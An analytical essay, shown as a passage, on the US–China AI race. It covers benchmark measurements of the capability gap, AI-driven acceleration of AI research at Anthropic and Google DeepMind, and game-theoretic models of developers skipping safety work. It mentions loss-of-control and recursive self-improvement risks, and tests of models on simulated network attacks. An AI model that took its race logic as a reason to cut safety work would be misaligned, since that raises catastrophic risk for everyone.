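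Other Chinese experts use the idea of shared danger mainly to criticise American policy. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development that would preserve the American lead. An article in the state-run *Global Times*, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), replied that the shared risks would remain even if one country won. It quotes Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, as saying that a winner-takes-all approach makes common rules harder to build. Xin also objected to using AI governance to lock in existing advantages. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, makes the less partisan point that cyberattacks, biological research, autonomous weapons and disinformation can spread instability across borders, so no country can manage them alone.

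A country that is behind benefits from persuading the leader that winning is worthless, which is a reason to be suspicious of the argument when it appears in state media. But Zeng also wants AI development to slow down, and the Chinese government does not.

### Replies

Even a small chance of dominance might be worth racing for, because dominance would matter so much. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the danger of catastrophe wouldn't deter a racer at all. If misaligned AI would destroy both countries whoever built it, waiting would protect neither. A country would then prefer a slim chance of controlling AGI to the certainty of being dominated.

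Tan's argument assumes that the country in second place gets almost nothing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute. The danger of a catastrophe gives a country reason to wait only if its restraint can make the catastrophe less likely. If waiting makes the rival less hasty, or leaves time for safety research that both can use, it protects both countries. Anyone who takes a small chance of dominance seriously because the stakes are high should take a small chance of extinction seriously for the same reason.

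China might not share this reasoning. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports that some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories regard an AI apocalypse as a distant concern, partly because they think their own models are months behind. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* points out that a September 2026 essay on the dangers of AI by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, put threats to social stability first and didn't mention extinction. In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, did warn that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but it didn't call for a slowdown. jacquesthibs's impression, in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

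If another country doesn't believe in superintelligence, an agreement is harder to reach, but the case for an American race is also weaker, because that country probably isn't rushing to build superintelligence.

The most practical objection is that if one side holds back, the other may take the lead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September that if the United States rushes into regulation, it "will lose the race to China", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too.

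In 2025 they saw little sign of a true race, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were open. Some of this has since changed. They had warned that one country's advance can push another into racing, which fits Beijing's decision in 2026 to press Chinese companies to match Mythos. Washington has been less consistent. It agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States hasn't always acted as if it were racing. But in November it restricted Chinese companies' use of chips rented abroad.

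A country can take some safety measures without losing much of its lead. Rendall and colleagues recommend publishing solutions to alignment, because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI more obedient may also make it more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more useful.

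### How much depends on superhuman AI

Parts of the argument apply to any AI race. Hurried developers make more mistakes, secrecy hinders cooperation, and automated weapons can worsen a crisis even if they are no smarter than people. Leads in ordinary AI also tend to be brief. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes benchmark leads as changing hands monthly and giving no lasting advantage.

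But some countries do gain from being ahead in ordinary AI. The United States earns far more from AI than China does, and the Glasswing partners had months to repair their software before Chinese models came close to Mythos. The claim that racing benefits nobody holds only if AI is powerful enough to threaten the winner as well as the loser. A preventive war over AI is also unlikely unless a government believes its rival is about to become dominant.

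Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this limit. They call competition a race only if the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Otherwise, they argue, it has no finish line, just as there is no race for GDP. A country that falls behind in that kind of competition may lose sales and influence, but it can still catch up.

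## What the measurements say about the gap between China and the United States

In 2026, one group of testers put China's best AI models 2.7% behind America's, while another put them eight months behind. The testers used different tasks, models and units, which explains some of the difference. They agree that the United States is ahead overall, but disagree about whether its lead is growing, which Tang Jie suspected in January.

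### Two months behind or eight?

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 with test results in which it scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, estimated that the same model was about eight months behind, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Six of them show the pattern:

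| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|--|--|--|--|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics contest) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

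DeepSeek's model did well in mathematics and science but fell far behind on the last three tests, none of which appear in DeepSeek's own report. CAISI used questions that aren't public for ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, so developers can't easily tune a model to them. Zhang Chi complained that Chinese companies tune their models to public tests.

Tuning may not be the whole explanation, because these three tests are also harder. When every model scores above 90%, as in the mathematics contest, a better model can't score much higher than the others.

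CAISI's estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's, though both testers had an interest in the result. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, and CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls. But CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

A separate analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a similar difference across 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private tests. There are exceptions, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came second on Artificial Analysis's private test of long office tasks in July 2026, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

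### How the score gap can shrink while the lag stays the same

Suppose a Chinese developer always matches the best American model's score on a test exactly six months later. The best American score is 40% in January 2025, 70% in July 2025, 85% in January 2026 and 92% in July 2026.

| Date | American model | Chinese model | Difference |
|--|--|--|--|
| July 2025 | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| January 2026 | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
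| July 2026 | 92% | 85% | 7 points |

The difference in scores falls by three quarters, but the Chinese developer is still six months behind. The scores converge only because no score can exceed 100%.

CAISI gets round this with item response theory, a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

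*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A given difference in ability always multiplies the odds of success by the same amount, but its effect on the percentage score depends on the task. Suppose one model has three times the odds of another. On a hard task that the weaker model solves 25% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 50% of the time, a lead of 25 percentage points. On an easy task that the weaker model solves 90% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 96% of the time, so its lead is only 6 points.

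On CAISI's scale, a model with 200 more points than another has about three times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times as high. The same analysis produced the estimate of an eight-month lead, which sounds much smaller.

### Epoch AI: seven months on average

Epoch AI used a capability index that combines scores from many benchmarks and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model available and calculated how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher.

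Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model. It reached 14 months because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. Government testers tend to measure the lag on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, so they find it near its lowest point.

Epoch AI's data for this comparison end in December 2025. By then, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months. Later Epoch scores suggest that the lag shrank in spring 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, between two American models from November 2025, GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). That put it about five months behind.

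Epoch's best-known figure for 2026 is lower still, with the best open-weight models trailing the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, from January to late May. But Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it was plausibly as good, given the uncertainty in the scores. Requiring the open model to score higher would raise the average to six months.

Not all open-weight models are Chinese, and some of the best Chinese models are closed. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, published in October 2025, put the open-weight gap at three months for the period starting in January 2023. For part of that time the best open model was Meta's Llama, so an American company was keeping the gap small.

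The lag in months can also stay the same while the gap in points grows. Epoch AI found that since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A developer that is seven months behind trails by 3.5 points at the slower rate and by about 8 at the faster one. A Chinese researcher who compares scores could correctly say that the gap has more than doubled, even if the lag is still seven months.

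### What a 2.7% difference means

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the smallest estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models, concluding that it "has effectively closed". It relies on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, which was 39 points (2.7%) more than the 1,464 of the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

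The percentage difference means very little because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the order and the votes would stay the same, but the difference would fall to 1.6%. The difference in points is more informative, since under the standard chess rating formula, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

That is a small advantage, but Arena measures which answers people prefer, not whether a model can finish a day's work on a large program. As Yao Shunyu said in Beijing, most ordinary users don't notice much difference between strong models. Stanford HAI also cites research by Singh and colleagues suggesting that developers can improve their ratings by adapting models to Arena. Developers in both countries can do this, so it isn't clear which country it helps more.

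Even on this measure, China was closer a year earlier. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 had 1,400 points and OpenAI's o1 had 1,405.

On Arena, the gap also depends on whether the comparison includes closed Chinese models. In March 2026, the closed model Dola-Seed was 39 points behind Opus 4.6, while the best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5, was 49 points behind.

### A shorter lag in cybersecurity

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, is the best evidence that China is catching up. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks, such as finding flaws in software or breaking weak encryption. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

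The institute also asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. Overall, the institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

These results may slightly underestimate the open models, since the testers didn't adapt their methods to get the best performance from them. But the American models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before the big improvements of April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The institute warned that its results couldn't predict how soon open models would match those gains.

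In July tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison was with more capable versions than the public can use.

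GLM-5.3 came only four months after Mythos Preview and nearly matched it at building exploits, but Barry's wider set of tests put it six to seven months behind. China's lag in cybersecurity has probably shrunk since early 2025, but by less than the exploit result alone suggests.

### How quickly Kimi K3's ranking dated

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) placed it third in the world on the company's Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Fable 5 and two behind GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also beat both of them in Arena's test of building web pages, according to an article with the headline Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot's own results were less dramatic. On the 35 benchmarks it published, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have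 Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

The headline was soon out of date. By 4 September, Meta and SpaceXAI had passed Moonshot, which was now fifth among the laboratories in a ranking from Artificial Analysis (2026). Later that month, K3 scored 44 on a different version of the index. At least six models scored higher, led by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53, according to a post that The Code archived.

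K3's distance from the top score grew from 3 points to 9 in about two months, but new American models account for only half of that increase. The other 3 points came entirely from the new tests in the September version. Fable 5, the top model in July, was 3 points ahead of K3 then and 6 points ahead on the September version, where it scored 50.

The same thing had happened in the spring. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Kimi K2.6 6 points behind GPT-5.5 at the end of April. Six weeks later, after Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index, the gap between the two models was 12 points.

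| Models compared | Gap before revision | Gap after revision |
|--|--|--|
| GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 | 6 points (April) | 12 points (June) |
| GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 points (April) | 11 points (June) |
| Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 3 points (July) | 6 points (September) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | 2 points (July) | 3 points (September) |

The revised tests may well be better. In September, for example, Artificial Analysis added 657 private tasks in which a model operates business software. If American models are especially good at long, practical tasks, older versions of the index understated their lead. But a chart that joined the old scores to the new ones would make the change in tests look like a sudden American advance.

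By late November the company had revised the index again, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gave that model 57 points, 4 more than in September. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the current version, including difficult programming and scientific work. Chinese models can still do well on particular kinds of work. In a separate ranking by Artificial Analysis, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, from November, came seventh with 1,809 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 1,753 at one of its settings.

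### Models that outsiders can't test

Most of these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. Epoch lists this as one reason its estimates may be too low, since the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. CAISI's published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, treated GPT-5.5 as the leading American model rather than the withheld Mythos Preview.

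The size of the American lead can depend on whether you count a model that has been released but is no longer available. In mid-June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index with 60 points but was unavailable. Opus 4.8 led the available models with 56, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 44. The American lead over DeepSeek was therefore 16 points with Fable 5 and 12 without it.

Unreleased models affect the lag only if the two countries hold their models back for different lengths of time. Suppose American companies wait four months between finishing a model and releasing it, and Chinese companies wait one. If Chinese releases come seven months after equivalent American ones, Chinese developers are finishing their models ten months later. If both wait four months, they are finishing them seven months later.

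Chinese companies have less money to spend as they compete for users and investors, which gives them a reason to release models quickly. American companies have held back at least one very strong model. So the true lag is probably somewhat longer than the lag between public models. But the gap can be growing unseen only if American companies are holding models back for longer than they used to, or Chinese companies for less time. Mythos Preview suggests that this may be happening, but one model is weak evidence of a trend, and no tester has comparable figures for both countries.

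### Which way the gap has moved

China came closest to the United States in January and February 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1. The gap then widened, and by December it was about eight months on Epoch's index.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Epoch's scores show the lag falling to about five months in April, but CAISI, using harder and more private tests, put it at eight that month. CAISI also describes eight months as the usual American lead, not a new low for China. The British institute found a shorter lag in cybersecurity than in 2025. K3 came close to the top in July but had dropped back by September, when new American models appeared. The lag seems to rise and fall with each release rather than grow steadily.

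Tang's claim is easier to defend if he meant the gap in capability rather than the gap in time. Frontier models have been improving faster since late 2024, so a lag of the same number of months now means a larger difference in what the models can do. That difference matters to a business choosing between Chinese and American models, and it would matter much more if AI progress sped up again.

The American lead is well established, since government testers, independent researchers and Arena's voters all find it. A general lag of between four and ten months is also likely for most of 2026. A change of one or two months is much less certain, because Epoch's estimate can shift by that much depending on the rule it uses to decide when a model has caught up. All these results predate the US restrictions on the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad, so any effect of those restrictions will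 show up only in models the laboratories release later.

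## Whether AI that does AI research would make a lead permanent

The lag between Chinese and American models didn't clearly grow in 2026. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, could widen it. The British mathematician Jack Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965 for the extreme case, in which a machine repeatedly improves itself and quickly leaves human intelligence far behind. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, describes the usual reasoning that the first country or company to get there would have "an unassailable lead".

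AI that does AI research can mean quite different things. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind describes a form that already exists, according to Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. Researchers use a model to write code, plan experiments and check results, which helps them finish the next model sooner, and that model does these jobs better. The model doesn't have to rewrite its own code or parameters. At the other extreme, Anthropic has described a future in which AI does all the research and only compute limits the pace, according to The Decoder.

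### What a speed-up does to an eight-month lead

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead of the follower and both are progressing at the same pace. The leader's AI then becomes good enough at research to triple the leader's pace. The follower reaches the same point eight months later. By then the leader has moved beyond that point by 8 × 3 = 24 months of progress at the original pace.

If the follower's research now speeds up threefold too, it will still reach each later level eight months after the leader, but the gap in capability will have tripled. A hospital that wants a model of a certain quality will wait the same eight months as before. A navy will be worse off, because its rival's software will be ahead by what used to be two years of progress.

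The follower may not get the same speed-up. AI systems that do research need chips, and so do their experiments, so a country with a tenth of the leader's compute can run far fewer of both. If its progress becomes only 1.5 times as fast, it needs 16 months to make the progress the leader made in eight, and its lag grows by half a month every month.

Copying narrows the gap. Suppose the weaker follower can read the leader's papers, distil its models and hire its staff, and that doing so closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month. Without copying, the leader would pull away by 1.5 months of ordinary progress every month. The gap therefore settles at 15 months of ordinary progress, where the two effects cancel out. At the leader's new pace, that is a lag of only five months.

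This is where each follower would stand two years after reaching the threshold:

| Follower | Difference in capability, in months of ordinary progress | Lag in time |
|--|--|--|
| Threefold speed-up | 24 | 8 months |
| 1.5-fold speed-up | 60 | 20 months |
| 1.5-fold speed-up, with copying | about 16 | about 5 months |

The result depends heavily on the rate of copying. If copying closed only 2% of the distance each month, the gap would keep growing towards 75 months of ordinary progress. Copying could also become harder just when it matters most, because rivals couldn't distil the leader's best models if it kept them for its own research. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) describes a similar argument by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. They thought that superintelligence, if achievable,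 would be hard to imitate quickly, and saw this as a reason to tighten chip controls.

A lead can also last for years without being permanent. Suppose there is nothing left to improve after 60 months' worth of progress beyond the threshold. The leader reaches that limit in month 20. A follower that has a 1.5-fold speed-up and copies nothing reaches it in month 48 and draws level. To keep its lead for good, the leader would have to gain a decisive strategic advantage before then.

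### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In these examples, research speed jumps only once. In an intelligence explosion it keeps rising, because each better model speeds up work on the next. Whether that happens depends on how fast research gets harder.

Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of a model's capability also doubles the amount of research it can do in a given time. Progress then speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows down if it takes more. If each doubling takes 1.6 times as much research, it takes 1.6 / 2 = 0.8 times as long, so a first doubling that takes 12 months is followed by doublings that take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If each takes 2.5 times as much research, the same 12-month doubling is followed by doublings that take 15 and 19 months.

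Bottlenecks also limit how much AI can speed up AI research. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that looks for better algorithms, sped up one step in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by about 1%, according to Playtech.ro. That step must have taken only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Research as a whole is limited in the same way. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half as before, research would go twice as fast, and better AI would not speed it up further until it could do some of the other half.

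Experiments are a likely bottleneck, since thousands of AI systems doing research can produce ideas much faster than a limited number of chips can test them. Google DeepMind researchers are developing a partial solution called Dream-RSI, which builds simulators from records of AI agents' past searches. Agents can then try thousands of search strategies without repeating every expensive experiment. Such methods would be especially useful to a country that is behind and has few chips, if it could get them.

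### How much faster Anthropic has become

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and people had done the rest as before, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true speedup also depends on the time spent on supervision, which would lower it, and on Claude's help with the remaining 74%, which would raise it.

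Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used economic models to estimate how eight times as much code affects research. If the new code is as good as the old, every one of these economic models implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree, and only Claude had checked the mathematics.

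Suppose coding counts for a third of research, and research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code when everything else stays the same. Eight times as much code would then only double research output (8^(1/3) = 2). If the real increase in useful code were only fourfold, output would be about 1.6 times as high.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. It compared models, including unreleased ones, using Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8); at the earlier pace, that year's progress would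 have taken about two years.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) emphasizes how uncertain that estimate is. If the estimate is right, AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Most of the benefit came from people using AI as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

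In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect, saying they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as without AI. METR gave this little weight, because people answered quickly and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a stricter test for such claims. Under this test, AI makes technical staff four times as productive if Anthropic would be equally happy to have no AI but staff who did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. According to the post, Anthropic's models were very unlikely to be that useful.

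METR's figure is uncertain. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR would not have been surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3.

Epoch AI has also found that progress sped up on three of four measures, but it linked this to the arrival of reasoning models, not to AI doing research. Their arrival can explain only part of METR's result, because the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024 and METR's earlier period already includes a year of them. But developers kept increasing spending on reinforcement learning after that, and METR thinks causes other than AI research played a large part in late 2025.

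Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish also gives a commercial reason in the full statement, which is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If Anthropic can keep its methods secret, followers will have to work out for themselves how to get the same speed-up, although they now know it is possible.

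METR had been less worried a few months earlier. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key areas. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Their concern is more persuasive because they changed their minds after seeing the data.

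### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, a second leading laboratory, found much less. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on its new flagship model, concludes that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) describes the company's evidence, a survey of 12 senior staff and several measurements. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's work. Engineers handed 11.9% of changes over completely to an AI agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs failed.

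Google DeepMind also tracks its models on an index of 92 tests. From April 2026 the index rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the data are compatible with either no speed-up or a modest one. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account in late November, attributing the faster development of Gemini models to advances in recursive self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had made a similar claim in October, the same week as the safety report.

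Both accounts could be true. Google released another model, Neon, in November, after the report's data ended. Kavukcuoglu may also count any useful help from AI as self-improvement, while the report measures whether the whole process has become faster. But he gave no figures, and he was speaking while investors were questioning Alphabet's plan to spend about $205 billion in a year. The October measurements are better evidence, at least for the period they cover.

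Anthropic's apparent advantage over Google DeepMind suggests that chips alone don't produce a speed-up, since Google has enormous computing resources and designs its own AI chips. If the difference is real, it probably comes from better models or better ways of using them, and a Chinese laboratory might learn to do the same with fewer chips.

### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, moved its estimates earlier several times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's Daniel Kokotajlo moved the date by which he saw a 50% chance of this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In another update that November, after METR's report, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human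 AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress a great deal.

The consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the autumn, and they expected full recursive self-improvement within three to twelve months unless governments intervened. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance for 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. OpenAI itself has a later target of building an AI researcher by March 2028.

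These forecasts aren't independent of the evidence from Anthropic. The November update relies mainly on the estimate that AI is speeding up research at one company, so if METR's figure is too high, the forecast is probably too early. Small errors also matter a lot when people extrapolate an accelerating trend. The median for the automated coder moved by well over a year in a single quarter, which suggests nobody should plan around a particular date.

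Forecasts have underestimated AI progress too. In February 2026 Brookings argued that progress had reached a plateau and that, without superintelligence in sight, the case for the strictest chip controls was weak. Models released since then have shown there was no plateau. The policy argument still makes sense, since tight controls are more valuable if a short lead is about to become a large one.

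### What Chinese laboratories are doing

Chinese developers are also working on AI that improves AI. Luo Fuli, who leads development of the electronics company Xiaomi's MiMo model, said in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the most important trend in AI over the next year. Chow reports that she told policymakers and investors at the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology event in Beijing, that developers could already see a practical path to it. She spoke three months before Anthropic's announcement on the subject drew wide attention.

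Luo's term may mean something less than an intelligence explosion. Many Chinese laboratory staff think of AGI as AI that can do human work, and for them a model that helps to train its successor may just be a cheaper way to develop products. Such a model, for example a good coding agent, would speed up their research whether or not they believe in superintelligence.

Laboratories that are behind can easily get the models they need. A Chinese laboratory can use Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, both of which are strong enough to do a lot of its programming. But much of Anthropic's recent gain came with internal models that nobody outside the company can use, three of which finished training between July and October. A follower can therefore get the speed-up that came with last winter's or last spring's American models, and it gets the next speed-up when its own models reach that level, as in the first example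 above.

Chips are the larger difficulty. An AI research agent uses a model as a customer does, over and over for hours. Huawei's linked chips are expensive for this kind of use, and these agents would compete with customers and experiments for the few chips Chinese laboratories have. Since November, the American rule on rented chips has also limited what the laboratories can run abroad. A Chinese laboratory with a model as good as Anthropic's would therefore probably get less research out of it. This is the situation in the second example, where the follower falls further behind in time.

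### What would show that a lead compounds

A lead compounds if being ahead makes the leader progress faster than the follower. Both the difference in capability and the lag in months would then grow. A growing difference in capability doesn't by itself show that a lead is compounding, since the difference also grows in the first example, where both countries speed up equally.

When the leader speeds up, the lag takes a long time to grow. Suppose an American laboratory was eight months ahead in October 2025 and then doubled its speed, while its Chinese rival kept to the old pace. For the first eight months the lag wouldn't change, because the Chinese laboratory would still be working through levels the American one had passed before it sped up. After a year the lag would be ten months, and after two years it would be sixteen.

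The 2026 measurements, which put China's lag at four to ten months, can't settle whether the American lead is compounding, but the answer should be clear by October 2027. If the lag is then well over a year on private tests that haven't changed, the lead is compounding. If it is still about seven months and American progress is still twice as fast as before, Chinese laboratories have also sped up or are copying successfully.

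Tests of released models could miss the acceleration in AI research, since at Anthropic it shows up clearly only when internal models are included. Evaluators would need to measure the speed-up inside laboratories in both countries in the same way, but METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that benchmarks, which make up most of the existing data, may not reflect how much research AI does. A laboratory could learn more by giving its newest model to some research teams a few months before others and comparing the teams' progress.

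Evaluators would also have to repeat the measurement. If Anthropic is still progressing at about twice its old speed at the end of 2027, AI has given it a large one-off gain. If it is progressing at three or four times its old speed, each generation of models is speeding up the next. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this acceleration in the coming year, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation, and Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

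## Why being behind can make a developer accept more risk

A developer that fears its rival's lead will compound has a reason to catch up quickly, and skipping safety work is one way to go faster. Researchers have used game theory to model this choice since 2013. The models are too simple to predict what any real laboratory will do, but they help explain when a developer that is behind would be tempted to skip safety work and how its rival would respond. The answers depend largely on how much the loser of the race stands to lose.

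### A worked example

Suppose a developer is competing with a careful rival that is ahead. If the developer is careful too, it has a 20% chance of being first. If it skips safety work, its chance rises to 45%, but winning then carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, with *C* measured in multiples of the prize.

Being careful is worth 0.20 on average. Skipping safety work is worth

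0.45 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) = 0.3825 − 0.0675*C*

which is more than 0.20 whenever *C* is below about 2.7. A developer that thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good should therefore take the shortcut. One that thinks it would be three times as bad shouldn't.

Now suppose the loser still gets 0.8, because it can copy, buy or download most of what the winner built. Being careful is then worth 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.84. Skipping safety work is worth 0.8225 − 0.0675*C*, which is less than 0.84 even if a catastrophe does no harm beyond the lost prize.

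| What the loser still gets | Skipping pays if a catastrophe costs less than |
|--|--|
| 0 | 2.7 times the prize |
| 0.3 | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.9 times |
| 0.73 or more | it never pays |

A belief in first-mover advantage can therefore make a developer less safe even if the belief is wrong. A laboratory has a strong reason to take risks to be first if it expects the winner to dominate everyone else, but little reason if it agrees with Robin Li that applications matter more than models.

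### Followers, leaders and equals

The example uses the payoffs from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models two countries that could build superintelligence. Each country either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. A country that pauses can still win. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

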